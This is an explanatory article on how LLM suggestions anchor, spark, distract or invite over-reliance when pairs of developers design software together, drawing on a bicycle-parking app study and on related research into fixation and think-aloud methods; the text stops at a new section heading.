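# How suggestions from large language models anchor or distract people designing software together

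## What is software design, and how can a suggestion influence it?

Software design is the work of deciding what a program's parts are, how they fit together and how the program will meet its requirements. It happens both before and during coding. People often design together, at a whiteboard or over a video call, and many now use a large language model (LLM) as they work. Developers train an LLM on very large amounts of text, and it produces new text in reply to a written request, or prompt. It can suggest a design in seconds. The suggestion can give designers an idea they would have missed, but it can also make them stick to the first answer they see, start a needless discussion, or replace a decision they should have made themselves.

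### What designers decide

In *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design*, Jackson, Cha and colleagues (2026) asked 18 pairs of software professionals to design an app that helps students find secure bicycle parking on or near campus. The pairs could consult an LLM if they wished. Each pair began with a requirements document, which described what the app must do. It included pictures of the screens and listed six features: find bike parks nearby, search for a destination and see the bike parks around it, get directions, pin where the bicycle is parked, read reviews, and collect reviews from users.

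That list leaves open nearly everything about how the app is built. Jackson and colleagues distinguish three levels at which designers work: the architecture of the whole system, the main components and their interactions, and the inside of each component. Designers move back and forth between these levels.

Architecture concerns the large pieces of the software. The designers have to decide which parts of the bicycle app will run on the phone and which on servers. The server side could be a single program (a "monolith") or a set of small functions that a cloud company runs on demand ("serverless"). One pair weighed these two options and chose serverless.

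The data model is the plan of what the app stores: the kinds of thing, the facts recorded about each, and the links between them. Here it might have a table of bike parks with names and coordinates, a table of users, and a table of reviews in which every row points to one user and one bike park. Small questions in a data model turn out to be questions about the product, such as whether a photograph belongs to a review or to the bike park itself. *Exploring Creativity in Human-Human-LLM Collaborative Software Design* (Jackson, Prikladnicki and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same sessions, describes a pair who got stuck on this question, opened Google Maps to see how it handled photographs, and decided that users could submit them only as part of a review.

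An interface, or API, is an agreed way for one part of a program to request something from another. For example, a phone might send a latitude and longitude to a server and get back a list of nearby bike parks. One pair at first objected to an LLM-drafted interface like this because people search for places by name, not by coordinates. They went back to the requirements, walked through what a user would do, and concluded that it would work.

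All of this goes into a design document that engineers can build from, usually a mixture of diagrams, table definitions and prose. The designers also have to weigh cost, security, speed and ease of maintenance, which a brief may not mention. The bicycle brief didn't give the number of users, so one pair planned for a small first version, while another added a cache, a fast temporary store, to load photographs quickly for a larger number of users.

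### Why the problem moves while people solve it

A design problem, unlike an arithmetic problem, changes while people work on it. Researchers call the possible ways of understanding the task the problem space and the possible ways of meeting it the solution space, and the two develop together. Kees Dorst and Nigel Cross observed that industrial designers would frame a small part of the problem, jump to a partial solution, and return to the problem with a changed view of it.

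In the bicycle sessions, the problem and the solution influenced each other. One pair had decided that reviews required user accounts. Later, one partner noticed users in the draft database and realised that the app would need a way to register, a need missing from the requirements. Another pair had wanted each user to have several pins, one for the parked bicycle and others for favourite places. When they came to the data model, they reduced this requirement to one pin because, as one of them put it, "That's easier to model". A third pair, who did not use the LLM, set the feature list aside and asked what a cyclist wants from a parking place. They answered that it should be safe, vacant and close, and their bike park table ended up with columns for vacant spaces and thefts per month.

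None of these designs is the correct one, and each early choice narrows what comes later. Jackson and colleagues report that one pair refined a data model and then asked for interfaces to suit it; changing the tables afterwards would have meant changing the interfaces too. A pair who assumed that the app would serve only the United States gave their database American-style addresses, a sensible shortcut for one campus but a nuisance if a Canadian university signs up. A choice becomes harder to reverse as other people build more on it, so an early suggestion can matter more than a better one made later.

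### Chat assistants and coding agents

With a chat assistant, designers read each suggestion before deciding what to do with it, and nothing enters the design document unless somebody copies it there. A coding agent is an LLM system that reads and changes a codebase (the files that make up a program) over many steps, often after proposing a plan. Someone who asks an agent to add reviews to the bicycle app may get back a working feature in which photographs already belong to reviews, although nobody discussed that choice. The designers may not learn of the decision until they read the code, and they may never read it.

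In both settings, a suggestion is anything the LLM proposes that bears on the design, whether an option, a data model, a feature, a plan or the code itself. The bicycle-parking pairs had only a chat assistant, so their sessions provide direct evidence about chat but only indirect evidence about agents.

### Four effects of a suggestion

People are anchored when they stay closer to the first proposal they see than they would have if they had not seen it. Anchoring is hard to observe because it requires comparing a real session with one that never took place. It is not necessarily harmful, since the first proposal may be a good one.

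A spark is an LLM output that leads a person to an idea the output did not itself contain. If the output already contained the idea, the designers have adopted it, which is useful but different. Jackson and colleagues count these two cases separately from each other and from a third, in which the LLM elaborates the designers' own idea.

A digression is discussion or work that an LLM output prompts but that does not advance the design. When two people are working together, it takes time and attention from both. A question that exposes a real fault in the design is not a digression, however long it takes to settle.

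Over-reliance is accepting an LLM's output, or leaving a decision to the LLM, when one's own judgement would have led to a better result. Leaving a decision to the LLM is not always over-reliance, since two designers who know little about mobile frameworks may do well to take its recommendation. Calling something over-reliance therefore requires some standard for a better result, which the definition of anchoring does not.

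Anchoring and over-reliance are easy to confuse because both can put an LLM's proposal in the design document. A pair might check the first proposal line by line and correct its mistakes, yet still end up with a design much closer to it than if they had not seen it. They were anchored, but they may not have over-relied on the LLM. Another pair might reject four proposals and paste in the fifth without reading it. If it is worse than what they would have chosen themselves, they over-relied on the LLM, but the first proposal did not anchor them.

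### The wheel of fortune and the flawed example

The idea of anchoring comes from research on numerical estimates. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. For each quantity, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to an estimate. For the African countries, the median estimate was 25 among participants who started from 10 and 45 among those who started from 65. This happened even though participants could see that the number was arbitrary, and paying them for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman explain that people start from the initial value and adjust too little.

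People can also anchor on a number they work out themselves. In another of their experiments, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably they multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from there. Something similar happens in problem solving. Neroni, Vasconcelos and Crilly, in *Computer-based 'mental set' tasks*, recount a study in which expert chess players missed a three-move checkmate when a familiar five-move one was available, but found it when the familiar one was not. Designers who work without an LLM can also get stuck on their own first idea. An LLM might add another, very quick source of first ideas.

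Research on design fixation, which is sticking to a limited set of ideas without noticing, began separately with a 1991 article by David Jansson and Steven Smith, who called it "a blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts". *Methodological diversity and theoretical integration* (Crilly, 2019) describes their three experiments, in which students designed a car rack for bicycles, a measuring cup for blind people, and a disposable coffee cup that would not spill. Some students received only the brief. Others also received a picture of an example solution that deliberately included features contradicting the requirements. The students who saw the example repeated its key features more often than the control group did, even when told to avoid particular features. A fourth study found the same effect among professional designers.

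The most telling part of the result is that people copied features that broke the brief, since nobody would choose those on their merits. Researchers also find that people's ideas vary less after they see examples, but this is harder to interpret. Perttula and Liikkanen (2006), in *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation*, point out that a typical example is often an obvious idea. The control group can still think of that idea and have it counted, but the group that saw the example can't, so it looks less inventive even if it isn't. Designers may also reuse part of an example on purpose because it works. A narrow set of ideas is therefore not always a sign of unconscious copying, but these explanations account much less well for the copied faults.

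A number and an example influence people differently. The number from the wheel carries no information and can only shift an estimate along a scale, so the experimenter can measure the shift by subtraction. An example supplies features to copy, some of them perhaps good. Designs for a bicycle rack can't be placed on a scale like that, so researchers count the features of the example that reappear in people's designs.

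A data model from an LLM is much more like the picture of the bicycle rack than like the number 65. Jackson and colleagues nevertheless use the word "anchoring" for designers who settle on the first proposed solution, and the term fits as long as one remembers that it is borrowed from research on numerical estimates. The classic experiments also differ from a design session with an LLM in other ways. Jansson and Smith deliberately put faults in their examples, whereas an LLM's data model may be decent, and keeping it may be sensible. Their participants were students who worked alone and had not asked for the example. Crilly and Cardoso (2017), in *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?*, also observe that most fixation experiments concern physical products and only a few concern software. The older results make it plausible that LLM suggestions anchor software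 designers, but they don't establish it.

### One data model, four outcomes

Suppose two designers have read the bicycle brief and ask a chat assistant for a data model. The assistant suggests three tables. *Users* holds names and email addresses. *BikeParks* holds a name, coordinates and a capacity. *Reviews* holds a rating and some text, and connects a user to a bike park. None of the tables can store a pin, although pinning is the fourth feature in the brief.

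The designers might notice the gap, add a table for pins, and move on to the interfaces. The result meets the brief. Starting from a blank page, though, they might have asked what makes a parking place worth choosing, as the pair with the thefts column did, and drawn something quite different. If so, the suggestion anchored them. If they would have drawn the same tables anyway, it only saved them some typing. The finished document is identical in both cases.

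Or one of the designers looks at the capacity column, remembers that riders will pin the place where they leave their bicycles, and realizes that subtracting the current pins from the capacity gives a rough count of free spaces. This is a spark, because the LLM's reply contained neither pins nor a count of free spaces. If the LLM had listed a column for free spaces, the designers would only have been adopting its idea.

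The *Users* table could instead get them talking about whether the app needs accounts at all, a question they settled twenty minutes earlier. They discuss it again and reach the same answer. This is a digression, and a similar one occurred in the bicycle sessions after an LLM reply referred to user accounts.

Or they paste the three tables into the design document without checking them against the list of six features, and the app has no way to store the location of anyone's bicycle. This is over-reliance because the LLM made a mistake that either designer would have caught by reading down the list, but neither checked.

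## How do researchers observe what a suggestion does?

A finished design document rarely shows how an LLM's suggestion affected it, since a pair anchored by the suggestion and a pair unaffected by it can produce the same document. Researchers therefore try to follow the reasoning as it happens. They can ask one person to think aloud while working, or record what partners naturally say to each other. Both methods miss some of the reasoning, including some of the moments when a suggestion influences it.

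### Thinking aloud

In a think-aloud study, people say what they are thinking while they work, and researchers transcribe and analyse the recording. Psychologists call this protocol analysis. The programmers in *Object-Oriented Program Comprehension* were told to say everything that passed through their minds, even if it seemed irrelevant. If a programmer fell silent for more than 20 seconds, the experimenter asked, "What are you thinking?"

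Ericsson and Simon (1980) explain in *Verbal Reports as Data* when such speech is good evidence. People can report what they are attending to because it is still in short-term memory. They can say a thought directly if it is already in words, but they have to translate an image, such as a half-formed diagram, first. Speaking changes the thinking only when the instructions demand information that the person would not otherwise have attended to, such as an explanation or a report on their own movements. The programmers also had to tell the experimenter whenever they switched files, which is a demand of this kind.

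A researcher can ask a designer to speak while reading an LLM's data model, but asking why the designer is keeping it is less reliable. Ericsson and Simon warn that people may not have access to the reasons for what they do. They cite work by Nisbett and Wilson, whose participants identified the causes of their own behaviour no more accurately than onlookers did. This is a serious problem for studying anchoring, because a designer who stays close to the first proposal will probably say that it was a good one, and may well believe it.

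The meta-analysis *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* concludes that people can think aloud without getting more or fewer answers right. Accuracy is a narrow test for design, because speaking might change how someone reaches a result without making the result better or worse. Psychologists also dispute the conclusion for insight problems, in which the answer comes suddenly, and ideas prompted by an LLM may come that way too. In *PointAloud* (Gmeiner, Fitzmaurice and colleagues, 2026), 12 building design professionals talked through floor plans while a program displayed short AI suggestions beside the mouse pointer. One of them said that speaking "forces you to organize your thoughts". If so, people reflect more in a think-aloud session than in ordinary work.

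Researchers also have trouble interpreting silence. Gmeiner and colleagues' participants saw between 56 and 94 suggestions each and responded to about five on average. One remembered noticing the text appear without taking it in. Others may have read a suggestion, said nothing and used it later. These cases look the same on a recording. People also often go quiet while reading a long LLM reply.

### Listening to partners

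Two people who design together have to talk, so researchers can study their reasoning without asking them to think aloud. Marian Petre and André van der Hoek, who also co-wrote both papers on the bicycle-parking study, recorded professional software designers working together at a whiteboard. Jolak, Wortmann and colleagues (2021), in *Design thinking and creativity of colocated versus globally distributed software developers*, gave the same assignment to developers in different places, who sketched and talked online. These developers spent less time exploring the problem than those who shared a room. All but one of the bicycle-parking pairs also worked at a distance, so if they explored the problem too little, the LLM is not the only possible cause.

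Conversation is more natural than thinking aloud, but it is an imperfect record of what people think. Ericsson and Simon point out that speaking to another person takes extra work, because the speaker has to find words the listener will understand. Partners also leave out what both already know, and they may argue for an option more firmly than they believe in it. If one of them reads an LLM reply and says "looks good", that may be enough for the partner, but the researcher learns very little from it.

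Partners also stop talking when they separate. Five of the bicycle pairs split up partway through to work on different parts of the design, and a person alone with a chat window has no reason to speak. A log of prompts and replies partly makes up for this because it records what the LLM wrote, but it doesn't show which lines anyone read.

### The bicycle-parking study

Jackson and colleagues recruited 36 software professionals in the United States through their own networks and LinkedIn. Participants needed experience designing software at work but did not need the job title of designer. They had worked professionally for an average of 11 years, ranging from one to more than 20, and 25 of them had used an LLM at work. Most brought their own partner, and the researchers matched the remaining two pairs. Participants were not paid.

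Each pair had up to 90 minutes to turn the requirements document into a design document. The average session lasted 82 minutes and the shortest 59. One pair sat in the same room and the rest met over Zoom, and all of them used whatever drawing and writing tools they liked. Each partner had a chat page that the researchers had built to resemble ChatGPT. It passed prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old, and logged every prompt and reply. Two pairs did not use it for their design.

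Afterwards, a researcher interviewed both partners together for 15 to 39 minutes. The data for each pair are a video recording with a transcript, the prompt log, the design document and the interview. The sessions ran from autumn 2023 to early 2024, although the two papers' dates differ by a month.

Both 2026 papers draw on these sessions, one to study how the pairs used the LLM and the other to study creativity. Their reports that designers settled on a first proposal therefore rest on the same observations and do not independently confirm each other.

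The setting also limits how far the findings apply to ordinary work. The pairs were starting a new app, whereas most designers have to fit their decisions into existing software. The researchers told them the design would be judged on completeness and did not mention creativity, which may have kept some pairs close to the list of features. Jackson and colleagues want someone to repeat the study with a newer LLM, but they do not expect the ways of working together, or biases such as anchoring, to change much. But a better model might produce first proposals that are worth keeping more often, and people might then check them less.

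### Creative events

For the creativity paper, Jackson and colleagues first looked for creative events in the conversations. A creative event is a moment of insight in which a problem and a solution come together. The idea comes from *Creativity in the design process* (2001), for which Dorst and Cross recorded nine experienced industrial designers thinking aloud for two and a half hours each while designing a litter system for Dutch trains. Newspapers made up 40% of the rubbish, and the cleaners complained about collecting them. The designers connected these facts and thought of collecting newspapers separately, which changed how they saw the problem.

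To find such moments in talk, Jackson and colleagues used five signs that Jolak and colleagues had already applied to software designers:

- a connection that simplifies an issue and yields part of the solution
- an issue that complicates the problem
- an appealingly simple solution
- a sudden realization
- a new understanding of the problem

Two researchers coded the first three transcripts separately, compared results and added codes of their own, including codes for analogies and for the LLM's help with the problem or the solution. One then coded the odd-numbered transcripts and the other the even-numbered ones. They reviewed each other's work and discussed disagreements.

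These signs are broad. For example, deciding that the app would serve only the United States counted as a creative leap because it simplified the database. It is therefore not very surprising that all 18 pairs had creative events, and this result is only weak evidence of how inventive they were.

All nine designers had the newspaper idea and thought it was original, but all 21 students whom an earlier researcher had given the same task had also come up with it. Because an obvious idea can still be a real insight to the person who has it, Jackson and colleagues judged the finished designs separately.

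### The LocationSearch table

One episode shows how the pieces of evidence fit together. Pair 2 asked the LLM for a database schema, the list of tables and columns in which the app would keep its data. In the reply, they noticed a table called *LocationSearch*, which stored each search as a location. One partner wondered whether a user's search history should keep the place the user chose or the words they typed. The pair opened Google Maps to see how it handled this, decided to store the search term, as Google Maps does, and changed the LLM's design to match.

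The researchers coded the partner's objection as a complication, Google Maps as an analogy, and the decision as an insight that led to a simple solution. Together these made up a creative event. The pair said enough aloud for the researchers to follow each step. If the partner had silently renamed a column, the researchers would have seen the change in the document but not the reason for it.

The pair's discussion of the table led to a change in the design, so it was not a digression. They also did not over-rely on the LLM, since they did not accept the table unread. Jackson and colleagues credit the designers with the complication, and report that the LLM itself did not raise one in any session. That credit is fair, because the LLM offered only a table and a person questioned it. But the table gave that person something to question. Without it, the pair might have stored search terms from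 the start, or they might never have discussed search history. We can't tell which from the recording, so it is also unclear whether the table anchored them.

### Creative elements and where they came from

A creative element is a part of the finished design that is new, surprising and valuable relative to the requirements document. Jackson and colleagues counted an element as new if the document did not mention it and a reader could not reasonably infer it. They did not count user login as new because it is routine. An element was surprising if the requirements did not make it predictable. Drawing on police records of bicycle thefts was surprising, but filtering results the way Google Maps does was not. An element was valuable if it served the goals of the app or helped to solve the problem. Pair 2's design contained one creative element, a set of metrics on how people use the bike parks.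 The LocationSearch decision was a creative event but did not produce a creative element.

The test measures how far a design departs from the brief, not how original it is. Four designs tracked how full each bike park was, and the researchers counted this as creative in all four. If an LLM gave every pair the same unrequested feature, each pair's count would rise, but their designs would become more alike.

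The lead researcher then traced each element back through the transcript and the prompt log to find where it first appeared, and the second researcher checked the result. Five of the possible sources were human, such as work experience and imagining oneself as a user. The other three were the LLM supplying, elaborating or sparking an idea. Sometimes the source became clear only in the exit interview, as when one designer explained that the filter for lewd images came from a similar feature at work. That explanation relied on memory, but it was specific, and Ericsson and Simon regard specific details that fit the other evidence as much more convincing than a bare "yes".

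Because each element gets only one source, the tracing can hide a joint effort. Pair 8 compared a bike park to a parking lot and asked the LLM for a parking lot's data model. The reply included the lot's capacity and number of free spaces, and the pair put both in their design. The researchers credited the LLM because it had supplied the idea, although the pair's comparison had led to the reply.

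### Agreement between coders

These methods all rely on human judgement, so it matters whether two people would judge alike. Jackson and colleagues used negotiated agreement, in which coders compare their decisions and discuss the differences until they agree, rather than calculating a reliability score. Discussion helps with subtle cases, but readers can't tell how often the two researchers disagreed at first. For most transcripts, one researcher also started from the other's coding, which may have anchored their decisions much as an LLM's suggestion can anchor a designer. The researchers took more care with the creative elements. After judging one design together, they each judged the other 17 separately before comparing.

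Cohen's kappa is a score for agreement before discussion, corrected for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each mark 10 of 100 snippets as creative events, but only five of their choices match. They agree on 90 snippets, the five that both marked and the 85 that neither did. Two people marking 10 snippets each at random would agree on about 82. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) here, or about 0.44.

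Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, recorded 20 programmers thinking aloud, with and without an LLM, and required a kappa above 0.85 when coding the recordings. Every five minutes, a pop-up asked the programmers whether they had just had an "aha" moment, and the researchers kept only moments that both researcher and programmer confirmed. This guards against coders reading insight into an ordinary remark. But the pop-up is also the kind of question Ericsson and Simon warn about, since it may lead people to look for insights they would otherwise have passed over. A high kappa shows only that two people applied a definition in the same way, and the definition could still be poor.

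### Reversed actions and similar solutions

Researchers can count reversed actions, which are steps that a developer later has to "undo, redo, or discard", such as pasting in an LLM's code that they then delete. This measure depends less on what people say, because an observer can see an action and its reversal on the screen without guessing at a motive. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) observed 14 developers, who reversed 505 of their 2,013 actions.

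The count of reversed actions is harder to interpret. Developers in an earlier study, before LLMs were common, reversed 1,104 of 2,084 actions, about twice the share that the later group reversed. The later group may have made fewer mistakes, or may have noticed fewer during their hour of work. A reversal can also be a healthy sign, since trying something and discarding it is an ordinary part of design. The count detects wasted steps much better than over-reliance, because a developer who accepts a bad data model and never looks at it again has reversed nothing.

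Other measures compare finished solutions to see whether people with an LLM produce a narrower range. Saghi and colleagues used a program to turn each solution into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that is similar for solutions with similar meaning. They then calculated the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of every two solutions to the same task within the same condition. A cosine near 1 means the solutions are similar. They left out incorrect solutions, because solutions can be wrong in many ways, which would make a group look more varied than it is.

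Two researchers also identified the main idea of each solution and counted the distinct ideas. This count and the similarity scores can give different results. If ten people spread themselves evenly over five strategies, the count is five. If six choose one strategy and the other four each choose a different one, the count is still five, though the group is much less varied. Similarity scores can reflect this crowding, but they may also reflect the form of a solution, such as whether it is finished code or a rough outline.

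### Questions that need a comparison group

Researchers can use recordings and logs alone to see that an LLM reply came just before two designers reopened a settled question, or that a feature appeared in the LLM's text before it appeared in the design document. Digressions and adopted ideas are therefore fairly easy to observe, but researchers can detect anchoring only by making a comparison.

In the bicycle-parking study, Jackson and colleagues let each pair decide whether to use the LLM, so there was no controlled comparison group. Two pairs chose not to use it, one because they preferred to solve the problem themselves and the other because they distrusted LLMs. Both of their designs contained creative elements, while five of the 16 designs by pairs who used the LLM contained none. The LLM may have caused this difference, or confident designers may be more likely both to skip the LLM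 and to add ideas of their own. With only two pairs, the difference could also be due to chance.

An experimenter can decide who uses the LLM and when. In Saghi and colleagues' experiment, every programmer did some tasks with an LLM and different tasks without one, and half began without it. Differences in skill between people and the effects of practice and tiredness then largely cancel out. But the participants were students working alone, so the results may not carry over to professionals working in pairs.

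Even a fair comparison of designers with and without an LLM would not isolate anchoring, because the LLM also saves typing and answers factual questions. Tversky and Kahneman could detect the effect of their wheel because different people saw different numbers. A design study could similarly show pairs of designers different first proposals and check whether their finished designs differ in the same direction as the proposals.

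To detect over-reliance, researchers would also have to assess the quality of the designs, which Jackson and colleagues left outside the scope of their study.

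## How do design partners bring an LLM into their work?

In the bicycle-parking study, some pairs never used the LLM for the design, while others had it write the whole document. How a pair uses the LLM affects how its suggestions can influence them. For example, a pair who only ask it how Google Maps gives directions never read a data model written by the LLM, so such a model cannot anchor them.

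### Four roles

Jackson and colleagues watched the recordings and sorted the pairs by the role they gave the LLM.

Two pairs gave the LLM no role. Pair 3 opened the chat only to make sure it worked, and one member doubted that explaining the problem to an LLM would take less effort than solving it. Pair 11 distrusted LLMs and felt they could work out everything they needed themselves. They looked things up on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and prompted the LLM twice, once to compare its answer with the site's and once to thank it. Salomon, Chin and colleagues (2025) report other reasons for avoiding AI in *An Exploration of How Generative AI Affects Workflow and Collaboration*, which surveyed a course where pairs of students built a system over 12 weeks. Of the 16% who had not used AI on the project, 35 feared that a wrong answer would harm the project and 32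 worried about becoming too reliant on AI.

Five pairs used the LLM to look up information. Pair 5 sent it four prompts, three of them about Google Maps. Pair 17 sent 14 prompts on subjects such as how to store access keys securely in a phone app. These pairs made the design themselves and wrote the document by hand. Pair 15 said they preferred "figuring this stuff out together".

Eight pairs used the LLM to generate parts of the design, usually as first versions to refine. Pair 16 asked for several parts, including data protection features and a deployment diagram, which shows the machine each piece of the software runs on. The pair then improved each part and made it consistent with the others. A member of pair 1 wanted the LLM to "get me in the ballpark" so the pair could concentrate on refinement.

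The remaining three pairs had the LLM produce the entire design. Pair 7 worked only in the chat, without a separate document or drawing tool. All three pairs still steered the design by adding constraints and asking for revisions until they were satisfied. Each pair had at least one partner with extensive LLM experience and discussed early on how best to use an LLM. Design experience, by contrast, did not seem to affect the role a pair chose for the LLM.

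The roles overlap. Jackson and colleagues place pair 10 among those who only sought information, yet describe one of its members using the LLM as a producer. The roles are better read as degrees of reliance on the LLM than as types of designer.

### What the pairs asked for

The same recordings and logs show the kinds of help that pairs sought. Most pairs sought more than one.

| Kind of help | Pairs | Example |
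|---|---|---|
| Create part of the design | 12 | Pair 16 asked for a diagram of the messages between parts of the app |
| Find information | 10 | Pair 15 asked about different types of database |
| Learn how to do design | 7 | Some pairs wanted advice on UML, a standard notation for software diagrams |
| Explore the problem | 5 | Pair 14 asked how many users to expect from the campus population |
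| Explore solutions | 5 | Pair 6 asked what the server side might look like |
| Make a decision | 3 | Pair 14 asked for a choice of framework |

Pairs also differed in how much they told the LLM. Those who wanted information usually sent short questions with no background. Of the eight pairs that generated parts, four pasted in the entire requirements document, while pair 8 mentioned only the analogy of a car park. All three producer pairs supplied the six features. But only four pairs in the study told the LLM about constraints or decisions they had settled outside the chat. A chat assistant's reply depends on the text in its conversation, so a decision the partners make aloud doesn't affect its suggestions until one of them types it in.

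### One chat or two

Neither partner's chat page showed what the other had typed. Of the 16 pairs that used the LLM, ten mainly shared one chat. In these pairs, one partner typed the prompts, often with their screen visible to the other, and both worked on the wording and discussed the reply. This resembles pair programming, in which one person writes the code and the other follows along.

The other six pairs prompted in separate chats while designing together. Pair 15 divided the questions, with one partner asking about Google Maps and the other about databases. Dividing the work this way works well for facts, because either partner can report the answer, but it is riskier when both chats are producing the design.

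Both partners in Pair 9 began by entering similar prompts, but their designs started to diverge, and they settled on one partner typing for both. Jackson and colleagues call this problem context drift. An LLM's replies vary even when the prompt is the same, and each reply becomes part of the context for the next. Suppose one partner's chat returns a bike park table with a single capacity figure, and the other's returns a table with a row for every parking space. If each partner then asks for interfaces, each chat will return interfaces that fit its own tables, and the partners can't combine the results without redoing one set.

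Partners who work apart can diverge even without separate chats. In pair 12, one partner kept using the LLM while the other worked on the object model, and they had to negotiate to make the parts fit. All five pairs that split up partway were among the six with separate chats. Separate chats may make it easier to drift into separate work, or people who like to divide a task may also like to have their own chat.

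Sharing a chat helps partners keep a common understanding because they have to agree on a prompt before sending it. If one of them thinks every rider needs an account and the other doesn't, the disagreement will probably come up as they word the request. They then read the same reply and hear each other's objections to it. But Jackson and colleagues did not measure how well partners understood each other, and the person typing did not always share the screen. A shared chat also shows both people the same first proposal. Pair 6 instead entered similar prompts in two chats to get different replies.

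### The partner as a check

In the interviews, some participants valued having a person to work with as well as an LLM. A member of pair 4 thought that ChatGPT would "have gone astray" if they had worked with it alone, because of their own wrong assumptions or badly chosen questions. A partner can correct such errors by objecting to a prompt before the LLM replies. Otherwise, the LLM may build a consistent design on a mistaken premise, and the person who supplied the premise would struggle to notice the mistake.

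The check works only when the partners know different things. A novice in pair 15 still wanted help from senior developers, since novices "don't even know the gaps of what we don't know". These are opinions, and the study did not compare pairs with people working alone.

### How the pairs examined replies

Pairs seldom put an LLM's reply into the design unchanged, and many compared it with the requirements. Pair 6 noticed that an interface from the LLM had no place for a photograph and added one, and pair 12 deleted material about parking because the requirements did not mention it. Pair 15 accepted only three of ten suggested non-functional requirements, which concern qualities such as speed and security rather than features.

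Pair 16 redrew the LLM's message diagram by hand in a drawing tool, and found and corrected mistakes in it. Redrawing is slow, but it makes a person decide where each arrow begins and ends, which is easy to skip when reading. Pair 2 drafted their own data model before asking the LLM for one, so they had something to compare its version with.

Designers can find missing or unwanted features by checking a proposal against a list of requirements, but they can't tell from the list whether another structure would have served the app better. To judge that, they need an alternative to compare with the proposal, as pair 2 had in its own draft.

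Jackson and colleagues report that novices examined replies as carefully as experienced designers did, unlike novices in studies of coding. But they counted only four pairs as novices, and one of those, pair 3, did not use the LLM. All the participants also knew that a researcher was recording the session, which may have made them more careful than usual.

### Developers outside the laboratory

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied many more people in less depth in *Using LLMs in Software Design*. They collected 3,217 ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared on GitHub between May 2023 and January 2025. They kept the 291 that concerned design and found 376 design tasks in them.

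In 121 of these tasks, the developer began by asking for knowledge, such as what a design concept means. In 114 they asked for code that met certain design constraints, and in 89 they asked for a recommended solution. Only 52 began with a request to check a solution the developer already had. The bicycle pairs also often asked for information, but more of them asked for part of a design, probably because they had to write a complete design document from nothing, whereas a conversation shared on GitHub is more likely to accompany a change to existing code.

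The number of rounds, each a prompt and its reply, depended heavily on the task. The median was five overall, two for design patterns (named, well-documented solutions to common problems) and 11 for architecture. Almost half of the design-pattern tasks ended after one round, but no architecture task did. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to context, since a good architecture depends on project facts that the developer has to supply. The producer pairs' long cycles of prompting and revising fit this explanation, though a long conversation isn't necessarily successful.

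Wang and colleagues also surveyed 65 practitioners in June 2025. Asked about benefits, 25 described LLMs as a better way to search for design information, and 22 said LLMs helped them catch flaws early. The most common complaint, from 32 people, was that replies were too long. People are more likely to skim a long reply, which can make their checking less thorough.

Only 65 of the 1,130 practitioners invited took part, and the conversations are those that developers chose to make public, so neither sample shows how common any practice is. The study also concerns individuals talking to an LLM. Its only evidence about teamwork is that seven practitioners valued LLMs for helping a team agree on what its terms mean.

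### Students who prompt together

Studies of student teams come closer to the bicycle sessions. *Using Generative AI in Software Design Education* (Jackson, Liu and van der Hoek, 2025) describes a class in autumn 2023 in which 36 teams designed a traffic simulator, nearly all with GPT-3.5. The assignment asked at least two members to write each prompt and review each reply together. Like the pairs who generated parts, many teams treated the LLM's design as a starting point, kept some of it and corrected the rest. One team instead started with its own design, listed its 12 classes, or main building blocks, asked the LLM what was missing, and got nine more to consider. AI was optional in the next two assignments, and only 15 teams handed in conversation logs for the first and 14 for the second. Some of the joint prompting probably happened only because the assignment asked for it.

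Pires, Kleinpaul and colleagues, in *From Prompts to Prototypes*, studied 25 students in four groups who used ChatGPT to make app prototypes. In every group, one person typed while the others made suggestions, much as the bicycle pairs did with a shared chat. Members of one group also drafted some prompts individually and then merged them. When asked how their group had used the results, 72% of the students said it had mixed ChatGPT's suggestions with its own ideas, and 28% said it had used the output directly.

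Pires and colleagues conclude that writing prompts together led to more relevant output, but one of their four groups doesn't fit that conclusion well. Its members decided on every line of the prompt together, but they used only one prompt and got a generic result. The two groups with better results had given more detail or revised their prompts over several rounds. Agreeing on a prompt evidently isn't enough to make it good, though with four groups and four different apps, the effects of collaboration, detail and revision can't be separated.

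On longer projects, partners may not prompt together at all. The students Salomon and colleagues interviewed often turned to AI before their partner, especially when the partner was unavailable, so they talked to each other less. Sometimes one of them brought back an AI answer and the two discussed whether to use it. The bicycle pairs had nothing else to do during their session, so their partners were always available. They may have shared so many chats as much because of that setup as because they preferred sharing.

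### Since GPT-3.5

Many developers now use coding agents as well as chat assistants, so partners may have to check a plan rather than a reply. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) followed 43 students who, starting in autumn 2025, built web applications in teams of four or five with tools such as GitHub Copilot. Those who kept control of their designs edited the AI's plan before it wrote any code, had it work in small, testable steps, and asked it to explain what it had written.

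Newer tools also need less explanation. In the 2025 practitioner survey, 11 people still complained that it was hard to give an LLM their source files, and one said that a project of 100 files in nested folders became 20 or 30 files in no order. A coding agent can read the files where they are, which weakens pair 3's objection that explaining the problem takes as long as solving it. The course that Cassee and colleagues studied also taught students to write project-wide instruction files. If every partner's tool reads the same file, a decision written there reaches all their chats, which ought to reduce context drift, though none of these studies tested this.

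Careful checking may also be less common than it was in the bicycle sessions. Some of Cassee and colleagues' students came to accept architecture and code that they could no longer evaluate. More capable tools may not be the only reason, because these students were also less experienced than the bicycle professionals, worked to deadlines for a whole semester, and often used unfamiliar technologies. Jackson and colleagues observed their pairs directly, whereas Cassee and colleagues relied on surveys and focus groups.

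## When does the first suggestion settle the design?

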